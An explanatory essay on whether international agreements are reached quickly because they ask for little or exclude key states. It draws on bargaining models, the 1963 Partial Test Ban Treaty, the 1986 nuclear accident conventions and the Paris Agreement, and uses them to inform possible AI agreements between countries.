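# Whether international agreements arrive fast because they ask for little or leave key states out

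## What is being claimed, and what counts as fast, shallow or a holdout?

An international agreement is a commitment that governments make to one another about how they will act. The time needed to reach one varies widely. Twenty-three governments took six months in 1947 to settle the first round of tariff cuts under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main postwar trade treaty. Their deal covered 45,000 tariffs. The Doha round began in 2001 under GATT's successor, the World Trade Organization, and had run for more than ten years without a result when Moser and Rose (2012) tabulated the history of such rounds in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*

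Some agreements arrive well before observers expect them. A sceptical reading of these cases is that governments paid for the speed, and it runs together three claims:

- Governments settled for nonbinding terms, a political promise in place of a treaty.
- They narrowed the text until it covered only activities that nobody much wanted to defend.
- They went ahead without major powers whose consent would have taken longer to get.

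An agreement can fit one of these descriptions and not the others. Each claim also has two parts. The first is that governments got a text sooner because they gave something up, and the second is that the agreement changes less because of what they gave up. The first part can be true without the second, since a nonbinding text might be quick because it is nonbinding and still change a great deal.

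The list is probably also incomplete. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff, 2015) examined a random sample of agreements from different policy areas and found that those with no expiry date took twice as long to negotiate as those with an expiry date or an otherwise short life. So governments may also save time by committing themselves for only a few years.

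### Depth, legal form, scope and participation

Suppose five countries fish the same sea and together land 100,000 tonnes of cod a year. The largest, call it Norland, lands 60,000. All five ratify a treaty that caps the total catch at 100,000 tonnes. The treaty binds them in international law, but none of them has to fish any less. Suppose instead that their fisheries ministers issue a joint statement with no legal force, promising to halve the catch within five years and to let each other's inspectors into their ports. If they keep their word, the annual catch will fall by 50,000 tonnes.

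The treaty and the statement differ in legal form: the treaty is binding under international law, while the statement is only a political promise. They also differ in depth, which is how much an agreement changes what its parties do compared with what they would have done without it. An agreement is shallow if it requires little or no such change, whether or not it is legally binding. By this definition the treaty is shallow and the statement is deep, at least on paper. The statement's port inspections are a form of verification, which is how parties check that others are complying.

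Scope is the range of activities that an agreement covers. Both texts cover only cod, so the fleets could turn to haddock. Participation is which states have joined an agreement and what share of the regulated activity they account for. The share of states can differ greatly from the share of activity. If the four smaller countries halve their catch and Norland stays out, four fifths of the states have joined, but they land only 40% of the cod. Norland is then a holdout, meaning a state or company that stays outside the agreement and whose conduct matters to the problem. If Norland's boats then catch some of the fish that the others leave, that part of their catch is leakage, meaning restrained activity that moves to those outside the agreement.

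Some treaties have required little beyond what was already wanted or planned. For most of their history, the international whaling treaties set quotas that roughly matched what the industry wanted to catch, as Raustiala (2000) notes in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*. Compliance was nearly perfect, although the Soviet Union seems to have falsified its figures. In 2002 the United States and Russia signed a binding treaty on strategic nuclear weapons. A White House fact sheet cited in Raustiala's *Form and Substance in International Agreements* (2005) described the treaty as codifying cuts that the two presidents had already announced.

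In European air pollution policy, a 1988 protocol bound its parties only to freeze their nitrogen oxide emissions, while a group of states went further and made a non-binding promise to cut theirs by 30%. Raustiala concludes from case studies that the promise led to cuts these states would probably not have made otherwise. He concedes that this conclusion depends heavily on an estimate of what would have happened without the promise.

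The standard definition of depth, from Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (1996), is how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Ideally, they would measure how much of the benefit of perfect cooperation an agreement captures, but nobody can say what a perfect treaty would deliver. Their definition still requires an estimate, because no one can observe what states would have done without the treaty. For this baseline they suggest either conditions at signature or a projection of the earlier trend, and they admit that both are crude.

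The choice of baseline can change whether an agreement counts as shallow. If the cod stock was already collapsing and the catch would have fallen to 50,000 tonnes anyway, the ministers' bold statement is as shallow as the treaty. Similarly, Raustiala observes that economic output fell so far after the Soviet Union broke up that the successor states came into compliance with many environmental treaties without taking any action to meet them.

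Good compliance is therefore weak evidence that an agreement is deep. Downs and colleagues compare states to school orchestras, which make few mistakes if they choose easy pieces. States choose their treaties too, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break. An agreement's requirements can also differ from its results. If nobody keeps a promise of deep cuts, the agreement is deep only in its wording.

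Legal form is easier to establish, though an agreement's title is a poor guide to it. It depends on whether the parties intended to create legal rights and duties, according to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*. Governments often choose the word "declaration" to signal that they did not, as with the Rio Declaration of 1992, but the 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong is a treaty. Informal agreements can also deal with major issues. Lipson (1991), in *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?*, points out that one resolved the Cuban missile crisis.

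Participation and depth are harder to separate in practice than in definition. Raustiala argues that states are least likely to join an agreement that would require especially large changes from them, and most likely to join one that would require little. An agreement can therefore look demanding even though the governments that signed it hardly have to change anything.

### When the clock starts and stops

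How long a treaty took to make depends heavily on which dates are used. In December 1966, the United Nations General Assembly called for the conference that produced the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies the rules for treaties between states. Delegates met in the spring of 1968 and again in the spring of 1969, for about fifteen weeks in total, and adopted the final text on 22 May 1969. The published text of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) gives 27 January 1980 as the date of its entry into force, when it became binding on the states that had ratified it. The Convention therefore took about fifteen weeks counting only the conference sessions, about two and a half years from the General Assembly's call to adoption, and about thirteen years from that call to entry into force.

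The start of a negotiation is harder to date than its end. One can count from the first proposal, the opening of formal talks or the final round. The 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests looks very quick only if one ignores the years of failed talks before its final round. Researchers also use different starting points. Simonelli (2011), in *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, studied 168 agreements and counted from the first written proposal to signature. Moser and Rose counted from the announcement that talks would begin to the announcement of a deal, which often came weeks or months before signature. By their measure, 88 regional trade agreements took 28 months on average.

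Framework conventions, which set goals and procedures but leave specific obligations to later protocols, make the speed of an agreement even harder to measure. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances in 1987, building on a framework convention from 1985. According to the United Nations guide, such protocols make treaty-making simpler and faster, but part of the work is already done when protocol talks begin, and leaving it out overstates the speed.

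Where a treaty requires ratification, signing it does not yet commit a state to its terms, although the state must in good faith avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*. Nonbinding agreements skip ratification, so measuring the time to entry into force makes them quicker almost by definition. The time saved is real, and Lipson gives avoiding ratification as one reason for choosing informal agreements, but it does not show whether the negotiators asked for less. A fairer test of the sceptical claim would measure the time from the start of formal talks to the adoption of the text, and treat the wait for ratification separately.

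Calling an agreement "faster than expected" also requires an expectation that somebody wrote down beforehand. *Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries* (Guest, 2023) gives such a forecast for an agreement between the United States and China to regulate the training of AI models. It assumes that alarm about extreme risks has already spread among policy elites and the public, and that both governments have responded by trying to reach an agreement. Guest expected about four years from the onset of that alarm to signature, with a 90% range of two to eight years.

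The estimate started from a weighted average of 4.5 years across five groups of past agreements. The group means ranged from 2.9 years, for multilateral agreements since 1945, to 9.4 years, for the inspection agreements that richer non-nuclear states made with the International Atomic Energy Agency. Guest timed the multilateral agreements from first written proposal to signature, bilateral arms control treaties (which averaged 3.4 years) from formal talks to signature, and the inspection agreements from a country's entry into the Non-Proliferation Treaty until its own agreement was in force. These differences in timing may explain some of the gap between 2.9 and 9.4 years.

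An agreement also beats a forecast only if it is the kind of agreement the forecast was about. If Washington and Beijing published a joint statement of principles within a year, they would not have beaten Guest's four years, because Guest had in mind far-reaching restrictions with verification. The same mistake is easy to make with older cases. If observers expect a demanding treaty to take a decade and a declaration appears after two years, the speed is surprising only because the terms changed, as the sceptic suspected.

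### Rival explanations of a quick agreement

The sceptic claims that governments reach agreement quickly by accepting a weaker text than they could have had later. The most direct evidence would be a negotiating record in which strong provisions, or a reluctant power, drop out as a deadline approaches. Comparisons of many agreements can also help, if the deeper ones take longer to negotiate. *On the Path to Trade Liberalisation*, a statistical study of trade agreements, reports that those with more provisions going beyond World Trade Organization rules took significantly longer both to negotiate and to ratify. A slow, shallow agreement is weaker evidence against the sceptic than it may seem, because it shows that time does not guarantee depth but leaves open whether haste reduces it. *What exactly would an international AI treaty say*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of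 the pandemic treaty that governments proposed in 2021, which it judges to contain no real commitments despite years of talks.

Defenders of quick agreements can accept much of this and still think the trade-off worthwhile. On their view, a weak text is a first step because it gives governments a forum, a reporting routine and shared data. These make deepening easier, meaning a later tightening of obligations by amendment, protocol or successor agreement. A stricter successor is not enough to support this view, since governments might have adopted it anyway. There should also be evidence that the early agreement changed a government's position. Raustiala, drawing on work by the political scientist Marc Levy, gives the example of Germany, which favoured stricter rules after learning from the scientific programme of Europe's 1979 air pollution convention that acid rain was damaging its own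 territory. Weak agreements that stay weak for decades count against this view, especially if governments cite them as a reason to do nothing more.

Speed and depth may also have little to do with each other. Governments agree quickly when they already want much the same thing, whether it is trivial or demanding. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, gives some support to this view. States first have to bargain over which of many possible deals to adopt, and the longer they expect to live with the result, the more reason they have to hold out for better terms. Delay is then a sign of conflict over the terms, and a quick deal suggests that there was little conflict. The LessWrong essay is more optimistic, claiming that negotiations end in strong treaties where countries have clear goals that they largely share. Testing this idea requires evidence of the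 governments' positions before the talks opened. If those were close together and the text still required large changes, the sceptic would be wrong to infer weakness from speed.

The disagreement is about what more time would have produced. Governments gave up depth or participation for speed only if another two years of talks would have produced a deeper text or brought in a missing power. If the same governments would have ended up with the same text, they lost nothing by finishing early, however shallow the text is. Nobody can observe those two extra years, so the best substitutes are rejected drafts, positions recorded in advance, and comparisons between agreements on similar problems. A correlation between speed and shallowness is not enough to show a trade-off, because modest aims could explain both.

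The answer affects what governments should attempt first on AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) already proposes a demanding agreement that would halt dangerous advances in AI capabilities. There are few frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level in existence, and most of them are American or Chinese. An agreement reached quickly could leave much of their work uncovered because the United States or China had not joined, or it might include both countries but require nothing new of the companies.

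## Why would a quick agreement ask for less or include fewer states?

Suppose five states each emit 100 units of a pollutant a year, and none would cut its emissions without an agreement. State A would accept a cut of at most 10%, B 20%, C 30%, D 40% and E 50%. If a treaty has to set the same percentage for all five states, and all of them have to consent, the cut can be no higher than 10%, because A would refuse more. Together, the five states then remove 50 of their 500 units.

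The political scientist Arild Underdal stated the general rule in a 1980 book on fisheries in the North-East Atlantic. When managing a problem requires all the significant parties to agree, they go no further than the least enthusiastic one will accept. Hovi and Sprinz explain in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (2006) that the rule assumes governments weigh the likely consequences and care only about their own gains. It also assumes that they consider the measure on its own, so nobody offers a reluctant state a trade concession in return for a deeper cut.

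Underdal accepted that arguments, side payments and political pressure can move a reluctant state. All of these take time. In the 1980s Britain was the least ambitious member of the European Community in talks on pollution from large power plants. Other governments compensated Britain's allies until Britain stood alone, and it eventually made concessions. Governments that cannot wait for such efforts to work can settle for A's 10% or go ahead without A.

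The other states can leave state A out only if the agreement can work without it. Underdal added this qualification in 1998, limiting the veto to indispensable states. Even a superpower may not be indispensable. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases entered into force after the United States had repudiated it.

Consensus is common but not universal. Hovi and Sprinz cite a database of environmental regimes in which unanimity or consensus made up 47% of the formal decision rules and 79% of the rules used in practice. They also show that unanimity can produce the stronger of two acceptable texts. Suppose only C and E are negotiating, and both would rather have a 20% or a 30% cut than no deal, but C prefers 20% and E prefers 30%. If they vote on 30% first, C can veto it, knowing that E will then settle for 20%. If they vote on 20% first, E can veto it, knowing that C will then settle for 30%.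 Under unanimity, the agreement can't exceed what the least willing state will accept, but within that limit the result depends on procedure and bargaining.

Once an agreement is in force, the need for consensus can protect ambitious terms. If existing rules stand until everyone agrees to change them, the member most committed to those terms can block any attempt to weaken them. At a conference in 1996 and 1997, Britain and some other governments tried to limit the powers of the European Court of Justice, but failed because they could not win unanimous support. Governments that adopt a text quickly may therefore find it equally hard to weaken ambitious terms or strengthen weak ones later.

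### What good compliance shows

All five states would probably comply with the 10% treaty, since none of them has promised more than it was willing to do. Downs and colleagues made their comparison with orchestras in an argument against the "managerial school", scholars who held that states usually keep their agreements without any threat of punishment, and that most violations should be managed rather than punished. Downs and colleagues accept that states generally comply, but they object to inferring from this that more demanding treaties would also work without enforcement.

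One argument rests on a model in which two states start with tariffs of 100% and agree to equal reductions. Both gain if both cut, but each gains more in the short run by keeping its own tariff high while the other cuts. As the agreed reduction grows, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of the treaty, so the punishment has to last longer to deter cheating. In a numerical example, the threat of returning to high tariffs for two periods is enough to sustain a 5% reduction, but even the threat of a permanent return cannot sustain a reduction of more than about 37%.

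A second reason to expect quick agreements to be shallow is that governments in a hurry may leave out inspections and penalties, which are often the hardest parts of a treaty to negotiate. If Downs and colleagues are right, governments will keep only small commitments without these measures.

They support the argument with cases because they found too few strongly enforced agreements for a good statistical test. The 1972 interim agreement on strategic arms between the United States and the Soviet Union froze land-based missile launchers at existing levels. Its successor, SALT II, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50–70%. By contrast, when governments created the World Trade Organization, they accepted deeper trade commitments and strengthened enforcement. A state that lost a dispute could veto the ruling against it under the old rules, but under the new ones a ruling stands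 unless every member rejects it.

The arms treaties at the end of the Cold War fit the argument of Downs and colleagues less well, because they made deep cuts with little provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that nobody can tell how much of the cuts to credit to the treaties, because the Soviet system that the treaties would have constrained was disappearing. They also concede that changes in technology, prices, ideas and domestic politics have done more for cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined.

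*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) is the best-known statement of the managerial view. It appeared three years before Downs and colleagues attacked that view, but it contains much of the managerial school's answer. No state has to sign a treaty that goes against its interests, so Chayes and Chayes see a good fit between a treaty and its signatories' interests as a sign of competent negotiation. They add that negotiating can change what a government takes its interests to be. For example, officials in A might come to support a cut of 20% after two years of studying the pollutant and arguing with colleagues from other ministries.

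If governments learn this way, cutting the talks short means they learn less. Chayes and Chayes suggest that the learning can continue after signature. They describe a common approach in which governments start with low obligations and raise them as they gain experience with the treaty. They also accept part of the selection argument, observing that states may reject strict rules in favor of looser ones if they doubt that others will comply. Downs and colleagues doubt that states can move from loose rules to deep cooperation without stronger enforcement.

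Both camps have discussed the rules on oil pollution from tankers. Before 1978, governments limited how much oil a ship could discharge, and actual discharges were several times the legal limit. Governments then began to require separate ballast tanks, and compliance became almost perfect even though the tanks were expensive. The managerial explanation is that inspectors can easily check whether a ship has the right tanks. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which would cost the operator about $20,000 a day. Because easier checks and stronger penalties arrived together, the case doesn't show which of them improved compliance.

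### Leaving reluctant states out

Downs and colleagues suggest that states can also get a deeper agreement by admitting only states that will seldom need to break it. The members lose whatever the excluded states would have contributed, but they can set and enforce a higher standard among themselves. Downs and colleagues say they do not know whether states really face this choice. The five-state example shows what the answer would depend on.

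| Members | Highest uniform cut they all accept | Units removed by members | Leakage that wipes out the advantage over consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | 10% | 50 | – |
| B, C, D, E | 20% | 80 | 37.5% |
| C, D, E | 30% | 90 | 44.4% |
| D, E | 40% | 80 | 37.5% |
| E | 50% | 50 | 0% |

The best group is C, D and E. They cut 30% each and remove 90 units, which is 40 more than all five states remove by consensus. That advantage is lost if A and B respond by emitting 40 units more than before, perhaps because factories have moved there, which is leakage of about 44% (40 out of 90 units). Smaller groups are not always better. Dropping C allows D and E to cut 40% each, but together they remove only 80 units.

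So going ahead without reluctant states can make sense even for governments that care only about results. It is a poor choice when the activity moves easily across borders or when the reluctant states account for most of the activity. If A emitted 1,000 units instead of 100, a 10% cut by all five states would remove 140 units, and the group of three would remove less even with no leakage.

Downs and colleagues later used a model to make the case for starting small in more general terms. In it, eleven states, ranked from most to least willing to control pollution, vote on a single policy for all members, and the middle member's preferred policy wins. That is the sixth state's policy if all eleven belong, but the third state's stricter policy if only the five most willing belong.

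### When the trade-off disappears

These calculations assume that every member has to make the same cut. If each state in the example instead cuts as much as it will accept, the cuts are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 units, or 150 in total. That is three times the total under the uniform treaty and two thirds more than under the best small group. Because all five states take part, the activity also can't move to a state outside the agreement.

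Gilligan (2004) argues in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* that a treaty can admit another state without relaxing the limits on its existing members. Suppose two committed states have agreed on strict limits for themselves and are considering whether to admit a third that will accept only a mild one. The third state wants to keep polluting but does not want the other two to pollute more, so they have no reason to relax their own limits. A treaty with two strict limits and one mild limit can leave all three better off.

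In Gilligan's model, each state wants to stay close to its preferred level of pollution and wants everyone else to emit nothing. One state proposes a list of members and a pollution limit for each. If every invited state accepts, the treaty takes effect, and members punish cheating by returning to their old pollution levels for a time. If any refuses, there is no treaty in that round and bargaining continues, possibly with a different proposer.

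One of Gilligan's numerical examples has five states. Without a treaty, four of them emit 1 unit each and the fifth emits 2, for a total of 6. A treaty among all five brings the total down to about 2.2, although the fifth state cuts its emissions by only a third. If the other four make a treaty without it, the total is about 3.5. The fifth state goes back to emitting 2 units, and the other four together emit about 1.5 instead of 0.8. Including the reluctant state therefore makes the agreement deeper for the others, because they value its cut and are willing to make larger cuts of their own in return.

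The result depends on assumptions that often fail. In Gilligan's model, an invited state cannot refuse to join and still benefit from the other states' cuts, because a single refusal stops the treaty for that round. In his example, the fifth state would be better off outside a treaty among the other four than inside a treaty of five, so it would have good reason to stay out if it expected them to go ahead without it. Gilligan acknowledges this limitation.

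The states in his model also do not mind if their rivals get easier terms. Real governments often do, especially when the cuts raise costs for firms that compete with each other. Suppose that in the earlier example no state will cut by more than twice A's percentage. A then cuts 10% and the others cut 20% each, which removes 90 units. This is much more than 50 units, but no more than the small group removes when there is no leakage.

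Some agreements need a single policy. Members of a currency union share one money supply, and a customs union has one external tariff. Gilligan expects the trade-off between membership and depth to hold in such cases, and he notes that European governments discussed letting a "hard core" of states go ahead with monetary union first. Limits on pollution, weapons or tariffs usually do not have to be uniform. Governments may still prefer a uniform obligation because it looks fair or is simple to write down, but a weak result is then partly due to that choice and not only to the number of members.

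### Why durable agreements take longer

Gilligan's model does not cover delay, because its states know one another's preferences and agree in the first round. Fearon's model does include delay. In it, two states can choose between two deals that are both better than none, but each state prefers a different one. They hold out, though both are worse off without an agreement, until one gives way. They then have to enforce the deal they have chosen.

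Fearon calls the values of the two deals to one of the states *x* and *y*, with *x* the larger. The yearly costs of going without an agreement are *c*₁ and *c*₂, and *r* is the rate at which both states discount the future. If they do not settle at once, the expected delay in years is

(*x* − *y*) / (*r* × [1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*)])

In Fearon's illustration, the gap between the deals is 1, each state loses 5 from having no agreement, and the discount rate is 10% a year. The expected delay is one year. If the states care more about the future and discount it at 5%, the expected delay doubles to two years. They value the better deal's future benefits more, so they have more reason to hold out for it, and they gain little by giving way today rather than next year. If the discount rate stays at 10% but each state's loss from having no agreement falls from 5 to 1, the expected delay rises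 to five years.

High stakes can therefore either slow negotiations down or speed them up. States hold out longer when a great deal depends on who gets the better terms, and settle sooner when the main stake is the damage both suffer until they agree. An emergency can speed up talks on a demanding treaty without making anyone lower their aims.

The model also supports the sceptic less than it may seem to, because it gives no reason to think that extra negotiating time makes an agreement deeper. Its two deals divide the same total benefit differently. A state that holds out for three years and wins gets a larger share, but the two states together lose three years of cooperation. Fearon thus offers only a reason why governments might take a long time over an important and lasting agreement.

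A different part of his argument fits the sceptical reading better. If governments expect that nobody could monitor or enforce a serious agreement, they have little reason to bargain hard over its terms. They may quickly sign something vague for political purposes, or a framework for further discussion. The speed doesn't make such an agreement shallow, so longer talks would help only if the negotiators used them to solve the problem of enforcement.

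Fearon notes that the delays above come from the least efficient equilibrium of the game, and that the states settle sooner in other equilibria. He adds that real negotiators can offer compromises between the two deals. In standard models where each side knows what the other wants, such offers lead to immediate agreement. When each side is unsure of the other's limits, the models' predictions differ, and long standoffs remain possible.

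That uncertainty matters for the treaty that removes 150 units, which requires every state to reveal the largest cut it would accept. None has much reason to be honest. E could claim its limit is 20% and hope the others make up the difference. Negotiators also have to settle five percentages instead of one. Unequal obligations can keep an agreement deep without losing members, but they may take longer to negotiate.

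### Ways to save time without asking for less

Governments can make the agreement last for a shorter time. Fearon's model implies that states settle sooner when the gains from cooperation will be short-lived, as when central banks intervene together to steady a currency. This fits the finding by Bearce and colleagues that agreements with an expiry date are quicker to negotiate. A short agreement can still be deep. For example, five states could promise to halve their emissions for three years.

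A short horizon also weakens the threat that deters cheating. A state that expects no further cooperation after the third year has little to lose by cheating in that year. Renewable agreements may avoid this problem. The parties expect to go on dealing with one another, so they still have something to lose by cheating, but they also know that they can reopen the terms. Fearon cites the political scientist Barbara Koremenos on why states build renegotiation into their agreements. A renewable agreement saves time only if its first terms do not become the starting point for every later set. If governments expect them to, they will bargain over a three-year deal as hard as over a permanent one.

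Escape clauses let a state suspend an obligation in specified circumstances, such as a recession. A state might be able to manage a 30% cut in nine years out of ten but no cut in the tenth. If the treaty allows no exceptions and punishes every breach, that state may accept only a 10% cut. With an escape clause, it could accept 30% and average 27% over the decade. Negotiators also wouldn't have to spend time persuading it to bear the risk of a bad year.

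An agreement can allow similar flexibility without a formal clause. Downs and colleagues suggest that political leaders deliberately set moderate penalties for breaking trade agreements, high enough to deter constant cheating but low enough to permit occasional cheating when domestic pressure is intense. In either case, if the conditions are loose or the penalty is trivial, states will use the exit whenever compliance is inconvenient, and the 30% will not bind them in practice. Negotiators therefore have to agree on who will judge whether a recession is bad enough to justify using the exit.

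An agreement can differentiate duties by giving the states that find compliance hardest lower targets, later deadlines or financial help. Chayes and Chayes describe the Montreal Protocol as the first treaty whose parties committed to provide significant funds for developing countries' extra compliance costs. A later deadline or a payment may persuade a reluctant state to agree without lowering the final standard for any state. For instance, A might accept a 30% cut if rich states paid for the additional 20 percentage points.

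Negotiators can avoid haggling over every country's figure by using a formula, such as one based on income or past emissions, but then they have to bargain over the formula. They can also let each state choose its own target, which is probably the quickest method and leaves no state out. But a state that chooses its own target, and gets nothing extra from the others for a more ambitious one, may promise only what it was going to do anyway.

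## Which agreements came quickly because they asked for little?

American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July 1963 to discuss a ban on nuclear tests and initialled a treaty ten days later. Their governments had been trying to agree on a ban since October 1958. The negotiators finished quickly because they left out underground tests. Governments made comparable concessions in 1986, when they promised to report nuclear accidents to one another, and in 2015, when they adopted the Paris Agreement on climate change. There is good evidence that the concession saved time in all three cases, but much less evidence that governments could have had a stronger agreement by waiting.

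### The Partial Test Ban Treaty

The long deadlock was about detection. A nuclear explosion in the open air scatters radioactive debris that other countries can detect from far away, but an underground explosion produces mainly a tremor, which can resemble an earthquake. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes a 1958 conference of experts, which concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric tests as small as one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tonnes of TNT) and 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. The United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, but the Soviet Union thought the inspectors would be spies.

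The two sides haggled for years over how many inspections to allow on Soviet territory each year. Washington's standard figure was 20. It later came to regard eight to ten as enough, and President Kennedy was willing to consider five or six. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three at the end of 1962. The negotiators had not agreed on how an inspection would work either. Khrushchev later wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet position was.

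A narrower treaty could avoid the problem by banning tests only in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where violations could be detected without inspectors. The United States proposed this in 1959, 1961 and 1962, but Khrushchev kept rejecting it. Kimball and Boese (2003), in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, date his public change of mind to 2 July 1963.

The first meeting in Moscow settled the main question. According to *338. Editorial Note*, in the U.S. State Department's published diplomatic records, Khrushchev withdrew his offer of two or three inspections. The American and British envoys, Averell Harriman and Lord Hailsham, replied that they preferred a full ban but would accept the narrower one without inspections as a first step. Khrushchev also agreed that France need not be an original signatory and did not press for the non-aggression pact he had wanted. The three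 governments signed the treaty on 5 August, the U.S. Senate approved it on 24 September, and it entered into force on 10 October.

Leaving out underground tests helped, and the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* credits this with opening the way to agreement. But the same offer had failed to produce a treaty for four years, so something else must explain the timing. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had made both governments more eager to reduce tension, and in June 1963 Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech that Khrushchev admired. Harriman suspected that Khrushchev also wanted to isolate China, which was quarrelling with Moscow over the leadership of world communism and would not sign.

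If Harriman was right, the Soviet government wanted the treaty partly because China would refuse it, so China's absence was hardly a concession Moscow made for speed. Waiting would probably not have produced a full ban. Khrushchev had ruled out even a single inspection, and the heads of the American armed forces wanted to keep testing in every environment. A member of the American delegation recalled phoning Soviet geophysicists, the specialists in underground tests, and getting no answer from any of them.

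The three signatories held 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958 and none after the treaty. France went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. EBSCO's *Nuclear Powers Sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty* notes that underground testing increased. Kennedy had committed himself to an aggressive programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories to win the support of his military chiefs.

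The nuclear powers held 178 tests in 1962, more than in any later year, but they continued to test for decades. About three quarters of the roughly 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945 took place underground, and the United States held more than 800 of these underground tests.

Further limits came slowly. In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to hold underground tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. It entered into force only in 1990, after they agreed on how to measure each other's explosions. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions, but it is still not in force because 44 named states must ratify it first. The United States and China have signed but not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed.

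### The nuclear accident conventions

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident two days later, after Swedish monitors had detected the fallout. Five months after the explosion, governments adopted one convention on notifying other countries of such accidents and another on providing help.

Both texts came out of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose board called for them on 21 May. Experts from 62 states met on 21 July and finished on 15 August. The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) contains the drafts, several rejected proposals and a record of the final meeting, at which several delegates remarked on the speed. The notification convention entered into force on 27 October 1986 and has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear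 Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. It was designed to take effect quickly and needed the consent of only three states, a number Argentina's expert found worryingly low.

The experts drafted the agreements in four weeks, building on several years of preparation. The United States had proposed agreements of this kind in 1981, and groups working under the IAEA had already written guidelines on sharing information and giving assistance. The American expert said that governments had not been ready to adopt them until the last few months. Chernobyl made governments willing to finish the agreements.

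The notification convention applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that has crossed or may cross a border and could affect safety in another state. The state where the accident happens must immediately tell the countries that may be affected what happened, when and where. It must then supply what it knows about the cause, the material released, the weather and its own protective measures. The duty covers all reactors, including military ones, as well as fuel plants, waste sites, the transport of nuclear fuel and various uses of radioactive sources. For accidents with nuclear weapons and fallout from weapons tests, article 3 provides only that states "may notify".

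Many of the experts had wanted the convention to cover more. Argentina, France, Greece, India, Iran and Japan jointly proposed to include every nuclear accident that could have effects across a border. The American expert had instructions to oppose any mention of nuclear weapons, explicit or implicit, which he said had changed only the day before the final meeting. He then accepted the voluntary clause, and the others agreed. Spain had threatened not to join a convention without wider coverage, and Iran had threatened to block consensus, but both gave way. India's expert complained of "congenital defects" in the result, and Austria's called the compromise somewhat disappointing.

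As the deadline approached, the governments that wanted a strong provision gave it up, and they said on the record that they did so to get a text. This is about as direct as evidence for the sceptical reading gets. Another year of talks would probably not have brought the provision back, though, because the United States objected to it on national security grounds.

Haste may have done more damage to the reporting threshold. Experts from Switzerland, Canada and Portugal complained that "radiological safety significance" had not been properly defined, and the Dutch expert pointed out that the state with the accident first judges whether it matters to other states. Austria, Italy and Switzerland had proposed a clearer trigger that would also require a state to notify others whenever it took emergency measures to protect its own people. Some experts replied that this went beyond their mandate.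 A longer negotiation could plausibly have solved the problem, since it was largely technical and several delegates asked the IAEA to start work on it at once.

The vagueness still mattered in the autumn of 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. French analysts traced it to the region between the Volga and the Urals. Levels in most of Europe were too low to endanger health, so a government could argue that it had no duty to report anything, and none admitted to an accident.

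The assistance convention is less demanding. A state asked for help must answer promptly but may refuse. Luxembourg's expert doubted that his government would sign, because a country that had caused an accident could bill its victims for helping them.

Even so, the notification duty was new. Sweden's expert said no earlier multilateral agreement had contained binding obligations of this type. Under the convention, the Soviet Union would have had to warn its neighbours about Chernobyl immediately. The experts from the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and China said their governments would report weapons accidents voluntarily.

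Both conventions apply once something has gone wrong. Governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which focuses on prevention, in June 1994, and it entered into force in October 1996. Parties must keep their nuclear regulator separate from bodies that promote nuclear power, assess the safety of their plants and test their emergency plans. They also review one another's safety reports at meetings every three years.

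The preamble of the 1994 convention cites both 1986 conventions, and its rules fill some of the gaps they left, including emergency planning. In 1986 the United States had opposed an Iranian proposal merely to encourage such planning in advance. But the 1994 convention is narrower in scope, because it covers only civil nuclear power plants on land. It is uncertain how much it owes to the 1986 texts, because the Soviet Union had collapsed in the meantime and Western governments were worried about the ageing reactors it left behind.

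### The Paris Agreement

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emission limits for industrialised countries, averaging about 5% below 1990 levels for 2008 to 2012, and none for developing countries. Under the Paris Agreement, every party sets its own target. It must submit the target, take domestic measures aimed at meeting it, report on progress and submit a new target every five years, but it has no legal obligation to achieve the target.

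| | Kyoto Protocol | Paris Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Governments agree to negotiate | April 1995 | December 2011 |
| Text adopted | December 1997 | December 2015 |
| Entry into force | February 2005 | November 2016 |
| Who has a target | Industrialised countries | All parties |
| Legal duty to meet the target | Yes | No |

Governments took longer to negotiate the Paris Agreement than the Kyoto Protocol, but Paris entered into force less than eleven months after adoption, while Kyoto took more than seven years.

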